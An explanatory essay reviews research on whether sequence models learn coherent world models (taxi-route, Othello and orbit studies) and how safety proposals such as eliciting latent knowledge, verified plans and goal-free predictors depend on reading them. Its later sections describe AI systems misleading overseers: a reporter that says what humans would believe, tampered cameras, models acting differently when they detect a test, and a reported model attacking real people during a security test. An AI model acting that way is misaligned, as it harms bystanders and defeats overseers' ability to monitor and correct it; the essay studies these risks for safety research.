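*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) represents Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way connections between them. The network is given no map, only training sequences that each contain an origin, a destination, the compass direction of every move and a final "end" token.

The researchers made three training sets. The first contains the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. The second contains the shortest routes after accounting for random delays, like traffic. The third contains random walks, which take a random exit at every intersection. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with 89 million parameters for the first set and 1.5 billion for the other two.

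All three networks did well on ordinary tests. The next move they rated most likely was legal almost every time, and 96% to 99% of the routes they generated for new origin-destination pairs were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

However, a program can score high on legal moves without keeping any record of the board. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A better test has to cover sequences of several moves.

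### Two tests on a map with five intersections

The paper treats the city as a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for which tokens are legal in each state and where each token leads. For a taxi, the state is its current intersection together with its destination. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two distinct states of the smallest automaton for a set of sequences allow different sets of continuations, though the difference may appear only after several moves.

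A small map shows how the two resulting tests work.

| Intersection | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | east to 2, south to 3 |
| 2 | west to 1, south to 4 |
| 3 | east to 4 |
| 4 | east to 5 |
| 5 | northwest to 2 |

Suppose that every taxi is heading for intersection 5, where "end" is also legal.

*Compression* tests whether the network treats two sequences the same way when they lead to the same state. From intersection 1, "east, south" and "south, east" both lead to intersection 4, so the same continuations are legal after each. The test samples 30 of the network's continuations of one sequence. The network passes if it also gives every move in them a probability above 1% after the other sequence.

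*Distinction* tests whether the network tells different states apart. For example, "south" leads from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4. The only legal move from either 3 or 4 is "east", so the next move can't separate them, but "east, east" is legal only from 3. Recall is the share of such separating continuations that the network accepts after one route and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of continuations the network treats as separating that actually separate the states.

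A network that used only the last move would fail both tests. It would propose "east" after either move south, which is legal, but it would treat 3 and 4 as the same place. It would also allow "south" after "south, east", because a move east sometimes leads to 2, but not after "east, south".

The trained networks had these scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Training routes | Legal next move | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
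|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The compression test is strict. If failures were spread evenly, a network that failed on 2.3% of continuations would fail the test on half of all pairs. The scores also depend on the 1% threshold. Lowering it to 0.01% raises the compression score of the network trained on random routes to 0.79 and keeps its distinction scores close to 1. At 0.0001%, compression reaches 0.99 but distinction recall falls to 0.11, so none of the thresholds gives a perfect result.

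The distinction test can also give a low score to a driver who knows the map perfectly but always takes the shortest route. On the way to intersection 3, this driver turns south at 1 and west at 2. Under the test, the driver would appear to think "south" is legal only at 1, although it is legal at both. Low distinction scores are therefore weak evidence against the networks trained on shortest routes. Their low compression scores are stronger evidence, because the perfect driver's next move depends only on the current intersection and the destination.

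### Impossible streets and forced detours

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's routes. Their algorithm used the true intersections and streets, and added a false street only when a route contained an illegal move. For the network trained on random routes, the resulting map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east and others that would have needed flyovers. When the researchers instead added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the map looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just random.

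In another test, they replaced some of each network's moves with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination in time. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

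The shortest routes average about 39 moves, so replacing 1% of moves affects about a third of the routes. About the same share of routes failed, which suggests that a single replaced move was usually enough to make a route fail. The network trained on random routes did much better, but with 75% of moves replaced, its score fell to 51% when the researchers forced the legal move it ranked lowest.

### The board in an Othello network

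Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes to read the position of the discs from the network's activations, which worked with non-linear probes but poorly with linear ones. When they edited the activations to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match, so the network was using the information about the board that the probes read.

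Linear probes also work if they classify discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, rather than by whether they are black or white. Nanda and colleagues found that the network records discs this way, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts, and that adding a simple vector to the activations was enough to change the network's representation of the board and the moves it predicted. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the same encoding even in a network with one layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples.

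These findings don't establish how the network computes the board. The 2024 post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reported that the network's computations look like a collection of separate rules. This is compatible with the two-step account in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), in which the network first updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Many local rules could together produce the right board in familiar positions and the wrong one elsewhere.

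Two of Li and colleagues' networks differed greatly on the automaton tests, a difference that ordinary tests had missed. The network trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 for compression, and at least 96% of its games remained legal at every rate of forced moves. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00, and only 5% of its games remained legal when the researchers replaced 10% of its moves at random. Vafa suggests in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* that random play exposes a network to the bad moves that champions avoid.

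### Orbits without a law of gravity

A network that understood its domain should also learn related tasks quickly. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by giving trained networks a little data on a new task and examining how they generalised.

Their main example was a transformer with 109 million parameters that they trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planetary positions had an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),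 which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

The new training data included two force values from each test orbit. The masses don't change along an orbit, so the network mainly had to learn how force varies with distance, and it could have calculated distance from the coordinates. The test therefore depended little on whether the network already represented a planet's mass. The original training may not have required it to, since a planet's mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier sun.

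*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) replies that transformers can learn a Newtonian model if their design favours smooth space, stable predictions and dependence on the recent past. The length of the input history affects which model the network learns. This supports the 2025 study's claim that accurate prediction alone didn't produce Newton's law, but shows that the failure isn't inherent to transformers.

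The 2025 study also found that Othello networks tend to group boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often drew the wrong discs but got the set of legal moves right. Such a network may have learned only as much of the board as its task required, like the value-equivalent models that leave out a lamp. That knowledge was still useful for judging which colour had more discs, which a transformer trained on Othello learned to do with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one without that training.

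### A second look inside the taxi network

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found an accurate map inside the network trained on random routes. Probes identified the current intersection almost perfectly from the network's activations. Other probes predicted where each legal move would lead, including moves the taxi didn't take, with 89% accuracy at intersections excluded from the probes' training.

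The network also uses this information. The researchers edited its activations to encode the taxi's position as a different intersection, one move from the destination. The network then chose the correct last move from the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% after edits towards random intersections. A separate part of the activations encodes the direction of the destination. After the researchers removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the network reached only 23% of distant destinations, down from 94%.

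They explain the impossible streets as failures to keep track of position. The network stores more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping codes, and on unusual routes the code for a wrong intersection can become the strongest. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar codes, so many of these mistakes don't immediately lead to an illegal move. Most failures occurred when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of positions in the training data met both conditions.

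They also dispute what the compression test measures. In all 94 failing pairs they inspected, the activations encoded the correct intersection at the end of both routes. The network lost track of its position later, during the long continuations. Strengthening the encoding of the correct position throughout the test raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. This is good evidence for their explanation, although the repair didn't close the whole gap.

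In the networks trained on shortest and noisy routes, by contrast, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections, respectively, using each intersection's average activations as a template. Their probes for streets mostly failed. Yet Vafa and colleagues' linear probe found the current intersection more than 90% of the time in the same kinds of network.

A successful probe therefore doesn't show that a network has a coherent map. A probe for position shows that the taxi's location can be worked out from the network's activations, usually on familiar routes. A map must also include where each move leads, and the network must be able to use it on unfamiliar routes. The network trained on random routes had the map but sometimes got the taxi's position wrong, whereas the other two showed little sign of having one.

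### Why accurate prediction doesn't force a model

Vafa and colleagues prove a result that resembles a selection theorem. A network reproduces exactly the legal sequences of an automaton if and only if, after every legal sequence, it gives positive probability to each legal next token and zero to all others. Like the internal model principle, the result allows no error. It also covers every sequence, however rare.

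The taxi networks didn't meet this condition. They were nearly always right on sequences like those in their training data, but a network can do that and still be wrong on rare ones. Detours test the condition by moving the taxi onto legal but unfamiliar routes. With detours, the networks that showed the least sign of a map failed almost completely. We would expect this if robustness requires a model.

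The taxi networks don't contradict the theorem about general agents either. Reaching a single destination is a goal of depth 1, for which the theorem guarantees nothing. For deeper goals, such as passing through a series of intersections in order, its error bound is zero on a street map, because every move has only one possible result. The streets could therefore be recovered exactly from an agent that met the theorem's premise. The taxi networks don't meet it, because they can't take such goals as input.

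The network trained on random routes also fits Nayebi's results. It separated states almost perfectly but did much worse at treating equivalent routes alike. Nayebi's results require an agent's memory to separate certain histories, but they require it to merge equivalent ones only under an extra assumption.

### Evidence that better training helps

More varied training produces more coherent models, and variety seems to matter more than quantity. The network trained on noisy routes did far worse on every test of its map than a network of the same size trained on random routes, even though it had more training in total (five passes through 1.7 billion tokens, compared with one pass through 4.7 billion). To predict random routes well, a network has to learn every exit from an intersection, but for shortest routes it needs only the best one.

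Longer training may help too. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary transformer on six passes through the random routes instead of one. It scored 0.65 for compression, compared with 0.50 in the 2024 study, and completed 85% of routes when they replaced 75% of its moves at random, compared with 74%.

The training objective also matters. Teoh and colleagues point out that a transformer can look back at every earlier token, so nothing pushes it to summarise the past. They added a penalty for failing to predict the network's next internal state from its current state and the next token. They prove that if a network meets both training objectives perfectly, its state must contain everything in the history that helps to predict the future. In practice, compression rose to 0.71 and success with detours to 95%. *Toward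 Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) also improved compression and robustness to detours on the shortest routes, by training the network to predict several tokens at once and adding an objective for its internal states.

There is less evidence that larger networks do better. Beckmann and colleagues found that a narrower network trained on random routes completed 78% of routes with adversarial detours, while the original network completed 63%.

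### Tests of large language models

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues also gave language models seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed, and its compression score was only 0.21. In the 2025 study, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly failed to predict gravitational forces from ten examples per solar system, although the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces.

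Tests show that language models have made clear progress on some tasks. They now track people and objects through stories better than humans do, according to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026). *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models often fail to use a layout they have inferred from a prompt, but that frontier reasoning models do better, especially when the layout is a simple line.

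Language models can also write world models that a computer can run, which makes them easier to check directly. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), 134 of 135 world models of games passed the validity checks, but only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference. The most common error was adding structure that didn't belong. In open-ended situations, 10 of the 11 world models that Claude wrote involved chance, compared with 1 of 11 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

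Keeping a model consistent over time is still difficult. In *World Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to keep a simulated world running. Scores fell as the researchers removed ready-made structure, and every model did worst at checking causal relations. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses tests with up to 64,000 changes of state and concludes that many tasks with real source code need better state tracking than current models have. *Latent Coherence* (2026) found that the consistency of probability judgments varied about 4.5-fold among seven frontier models and was unrelated to how long they reasoned.

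These tests measure different things, so they can't show how much compression scores have risen since GPT-4. But they suggest that a system can still get the right answer without having a consistent model.

### Answers to the five questions

These answers are for sequence models trained to predict the next token, with the taxi networks as the main example.

1. *What varies?* The sequences, which come from one fixed distribution during training. Detours then produce sequences that are rare or absent in that distribution.
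2. *Does the system receive word of the change?* Forced moves appear in the sequence, but nothing marks them as forced or warns of more to come.
3. *How much error still counts as success?* A small average error on the training distribution. Predictions after rare sequences may be very poor.
4. *What must the model describe?* Only what improves prediction on common sequences. Exact prediction after every legal sequence would require the network to reproduce all the rules about what is legal.
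5. *Where does the model sit?* In the network's activations, if it has one. Probes find positions and boards there, and edits to them show that some networks use what the probes find.

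## Safety proposals that depend on reading a system's world model

Researchers could see where the taxi networks went wrong because they had the true street map. The overseers of a very capable system may have no such map, and the system may have better information about its surroundings than they do. Richens and colleagues think their theorem can help, describing it as a theoretical guarantee that people can extract an accurate world model from any sufficiently capable agent. The extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks, where they expect problems such as reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the designers wanted) to become important.

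Such a guarantee would be valuable because several safety proposals require a good model of the world, and there is no obvious way to get one. But the proposals require very different kinds of model.

### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical vault that guards a diamond. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. A search algorithm then looks for a sequence whose predicted video seems good to people. Those actions might protect the diamond, but they might also replace it with a convincing fake.

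To predict the video correctly, the network must somehow take the swap into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply reliable answers only for videos they understand, and two different reporters fit those answers equally well. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms, while a *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would believe. The two disagree only when the video would fool people. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training videos, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator only 990, so training favours the simulator even though the researchers want the translator.

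Christiano and colleagues looked for training methods that would favour the translator, then for cases in which each method would fail. One method is to reward simplicity, which fails if the predictor works with something like individual atoms, because translating atoms into "the diamond is in the room" could be more complex than imitating a person.

Another method is to reward reporters that need only the early stages of the predictor's computation. Suppose a robber tampers with the camera so that it always shows the diamond in place, then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it may still be stolen. The method can therefore reward a reporter for saying what people will believe instead of what will happen, because the belief can be predicted sooner. Christiano and colleagues thought it more promising to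 limit the reporter's own computation, since a reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge can reuse work the predictor has already done, but they left this for further research.

For this proposal to work, people must be able to get the system's own information in human terms in exactly the cases where they can't check the answer. They don't need its whole world model. In a talk abstract posted by Gerlach, Christiano says that eliciting such knowledge would go much of the way towards safe deployment, even if it worked only in the most straightforward cases.

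Today's language models can answer such questions in fluent English, but Christiano and colleagues warned that it may become less and less clear whether a model is explaining its own beliefs or predicting what a person would say.

### Checking plans against an explicit model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes relying on proofs rather than on an AI system's answers. The design combines a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. Dalrymple has led a research programme on this approach, Safeguarded AI, at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

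A proof of this kind is only as reliable as the model. Suppose a warehouse robot's plan has 1,000 steps, and the model gives each step a 0.0001 probability of a collision, so the whole plan has a 10% risk. If the true probability per step is 0.0006, the risk is 45%. The theorem about general agents would allow an error this large even for a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals 5,300 subgoals deep.

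The model also has to be in a form a verifier can process. According to *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026), methods that construct provably correct policies need explicit, finite models, and they are impractical in open-ended settings because exploring large state spaces takes too much computation. Delgrange proposes that agents learn models designed for verification from the start and keep a running estimate of how far each part can be trusted. In one version, a language model writes the world model as a program and revises it when a verifier finds a counterexample. The proposal is a research agenda, not a working system, but it doesn't depend on extracting a model from an agent trained without one.

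### A predictor with no goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals. As a safeguard, it would estimate the probability that another system's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if the estimate were too high. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop such systems.

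This proposal needs a separate model that reliably estimates the probability of harm, at least for the actions the agent is likely to propose. Nobody has to read the agent's world model unless the agent has information that the separate model lacks.

Recent evidence suggests that a separate check could be useful. During a security test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. In those cases, a safeguard that asked the same model about harm would have raised an alarm. The finding also shows that a system can answer a question correctly without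 acting on the answer.

However, a predictor with no goals can still be unsafe to search against. The predictor in the diamond example has no goals either, and the danger comes from the search for plans that look good. If a safeguard wrongly approves one in 10,000 dangerous plans, a search that tries 100,000 of them will find about ten that pass.

### Redirecting a system's own search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposes changing what a system aims at. Researchers would find the part of the network that searches for plans, find the network's internal concept for something like "what the user intends", and make that concept the target of the search. This would remove the problem that training can give a system a different goal from the one its designers chose.

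Wentworth's proposal to retarget a system's search requires a general search process that is separate from the system's goals, and a world model whose concepts match human ones closely enough to serve as targets. Critics in the comments doubt that trained systems will have such a search. One points out that a chess program relies on shortcuts that only help it win. If someone changed its goal to keeping as many pawns as possible, its table of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance, which ignores the walls, helps in finding a path to any destination.

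There is some evidence for separable goals in small networks. The taxi network that Beckmann and colleagues studied stored the direction of its destination separately from its map, though this doesn't show that the network searched for routes.

*The pointer resolution problem* raises a different objection, that a network may have only very fuzzy concepts for what people care about. Wentworth himself doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because someone still has to choose the right target.

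### What the theorem supplies

The table compares what each proposal needs with what the theorem about general agents provides.

| | Whose information? | In what form? | Must the system use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge | The system's own | Answers to human questions | Yes, to make its predictions |
| Checking plans | Anyone's, if it is accurate | An explicit model with known limits | No |
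| Predictor as a safeguard | The predictor's | Probabilities of harm | Only the predictor must |
| Redirecting a search | The system's own | Concepts that can serve as targets | Yes, to make its plans |
| *Theorem about general agents* | *An observer's estimate of the environment* | *A table of transition probabilities* | *Not shown* |

The theorem fits plan checking best, because it doesn't matter to a verifier whether the agent uses the model. It helps least with Wentworth's proposal to redirect a search. The theorem's agent already pursues any goal it receives, so it doesn't need redirecting, while Wentworth's method is for systems that may be pursuing something else.

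### A million states

Even where a table of probabilities would be enough, recovering it may be impractical. In an environment with a million states and five actions, the procedure that Richens and colleagues use in their proof would go through 5 trillion combinations of state, action and next state. With bets on 50 tries, a binary search finds each switching point in about six questions, so the full table would take 30 trillion questions, or about 950 years at a thousand questions a second.

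An observer would need far fewer questions if each action had only a few likely results. Goals can refer to sets of states, so the observer can ask about half of the states, then half of the remainder, and so on. If each action has five likely results, the observer can find them with fewer than 200 questions and estimate their probabilities with about 30 more. The total falls to about a billion questions, or 12 days. This shortcut can miss any result with a probability below about 1.4%, because such a result probably won't occur in 50 tries.

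Each question can also be very long, because stating a bet on 50 tries means listing about 10¹⁵ alternative sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* avoids this problem by using goals with only two alternatives.

Visiting every state might be manageable when there are a million of them, but a world described by only twenty yes-or-no facts already has about that many. With 300 such facts, there are more states than atoms in the observable universe, and no procedure that visits each one can work.

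A causal network can be far smaller than a full table, because it describes each mechanism separately. Levine asks how many experiments it would take to recover a network if each question returned a single sampled action, and how that number depends on the agent's regret. He suggests starting with networks of two variables. Sampling alone could require many repetitions. If an agent gives one of two answers 55% of the time, an observer needs about 400 repetitions to be reasonably sure that the split isn't 50/50.

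### The state of a language-model agent

The procedure also requires the observer to already have a list of states. It isn't clear what these states would be for a language-model agent that maintains a company's software.

The state could be the transcript of everything the agent has read and written, but the theorem requires that the agent be able to return to earlier states, and a transcript only gets longer. The state could instead be the full condition of the company's computers and the people who use them, but the agent sees only a small part of that. An observer could also choose some readable facts as the state, such as whether the tests pass and whether a backup exists. What happens next will often depend on something not on the list, so the transition probabilities won't stay fixed.

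Levine asks whose variables the recovered model would use, and whether a very different mind could divide the world into concepts that ours can't express. He cites work by Wentworth and Lorell on conditions under which two models that make the same predictions must have hidden variables that translate into each other. If people and AI systems met such conditions, that would provide some of the translation that Christiano and colleagues need. The theorem about general agents can't provide this translation because it assumes a shared list of states.

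The assumption that the agent can always return to an earlier state also excludes many of the events that matter most for safety. The observer estimates a probability by offering bets on 50 repetitions of the same action in the same state, but an irreversible action, such as deleting a company's only backup, can't be repeated.

### True probabilities and the agent's beliefs

Suppose a drawer opens on half of all pulls, but a robot betting on 50 pulls switches sides only when the limit reaches 40 openings. The recovery procedure then estimates the drawer's chance of opening at 0.79. That estimate is wrong, but it may accurately reflect what the robot believes.

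Richens and colleagues discuss both readings. Their main theorem assumes that the agent does well in the real environment, so the procedure returns the environment's probabilities. If the agent instead acts almost optimally according to its own model, the same procedure returns that model, with the same limit on the error. An observer who doesn't know which assumption holds can't tell whether the result describes the world or the agent's mistakes. A verifier needs the true 0.5, while someone predicting what the robot will do needs the 0.79.

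Both readings assume the observer knows the agent's goal. Levine explains that if the goal is also unknown, behaviour alone can't determine the goal and the model, because many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. A system that keeps the vault locked may want to protect the diamond and believe thieves are outside, or it may want to steal the diamond later and believe the police are outside.

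Recovering a world model by questioning an agent also assumes that the agent acts in tests as it would in use. A system that recognised the bets as a test could answer them according to a false model and act on a better one elsewhere. This may be getting harder to catch, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that make AI systems monitorable.

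### Reading activations instead of behaviour

The best way to address these problems is to look inside the network. A system that gives misleading answers still has to compute its actions from some information, and researchers can look for that information without relying on its answers. They can also edit what they find, as with the Othello and taxi networks, to test whether the system uses it, which they can't learn from any list of bets.

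Companies already use a version of this method on their most capable models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator had tools for reading the model's internal states. A judge then scored whether those readings connected a state to a concrete choice. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge concluded that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected its behavior, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5.

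These readings concern a belief that the model may never express and connect it to decisions, which is much closer to what Christiano and Wentworth need than a table of probabilities. However, the conclusions depend on the judge, and cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Recognising one belief is also much easier than recovering a whole world model.

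The case for the strategy is therefore that capable systems can't avoid having the information, and that tools for finding it are improving.

### Accuracy without readability

The strongest reason for doubt is that a model can become more accurate without becoming easier to read. The theorem guarantees smaller errors as an agent improves, but it doesn't limit how complicated it may be to translate the agent's model into human concepts. Christiano and colleagues think that networks could become less comprehensible as they surpass human abilities. If a system predicted crimes from patterns that humans have no names for, its model could be very accurate and still give an overseer no simple way to learn about the diamond from it.

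The guarantee of an accurate model is also hard to apply where people need it most, because it covers only agents that are already capable. Lu and colleagues' results imply that an overseer can't check an agent's competence without some independent knowledge of the environment. And someone must build and run a potentially dangerous agent before extracting the model that would make it safe.

The theorem is a good reason to fund research on extracting world models, but not to deploy a system on the assumption that somebody will be able to read its world model later.

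### What a partial or incoherent model still allows

A real system's world model may leave out whatever doesn't affect the system's rewards, or be inconsistent in unusual situations. These flaws would weaken the four proposals to different degrees.

A reporter can still be useful if the predictor tracks only part of the world. An overseer who learns that the camera is unreliable can reject the plan without finding out how the tampering works. An inconsistent predictor is a bigger problem. One of Christiano and colleagues' ideas for catching a human simulator is to compare its answers about two nearly identical scenes, one where the tampering is obvious and one where it is hidden. An honest reporter will also fail this comparison if the predictor is inconsistent.

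Plan checking can still work when the world model has gaps, if the verifier marks them. Delgrange describes a warehouse robot that finds a rarely used shortcut. Its model predicts that the route is safe, but only because the robot has never seen the forklifts there. The verifier should label the route uncertified and send the robot another way. Where the data fit several models, the verifier can accept a new policy only if it is an improvement in all of them. The drawback is that the robot may have to refuse many plans that are actually safe.

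A predictor can likewise block an action because it is uncertain, provided that it can detect its own uncertainty. If its estimates vary with the wording of the question, an overseer could ask in several ways and act on the highest estimate of harm. This would catch some errors, but not those that occur with every wording.

Redirecting a search has the least room for error, because a missing or fuzzy concept can't serve as a reliable target. *Is Interpretability All We Need?* suggests a more modest option, which is to use detectors for dangerous concepts to warn users. A warning for "supervillainy" is no concern while a model is writing a superhero comic, but if it appears while the model is planning a disarmament conference, the user discards the text and starts again. The detectors can raise many false alarms as long as they miss very little. They require only a few concepts that researchers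 can recognise reliably, not a complete world model or a separate search.

### Answers to the five questions

These answers are for the four proposals together.

1. *What varies?* The plans, questions or targets that people give the system, and the conditions it meets after testing.
2. *Does the system receive word of the change?* It receives each question or target. Nobody need announce the move from testing to real use, though the system may detect it.
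3. *How much error still counts as success?* Very little where a mistake could be catastrophic. Christiano and colleagues want no clearly false answers to simple questions, while verifiers and predictors can work with a stated probability of harm.
4. *What must the model describe?* Whatever people need to judge a plan, including hidden, rare and irreversible effects. For redirecting a search, it must also include the intended target.
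5. *Where does the model sit?* In the system's own activations for eliciting knowledge and redirecting a search. Plan checking uses an explicit model that a verifier can process, and Bengio and colleagues put the model in a separate predictor.
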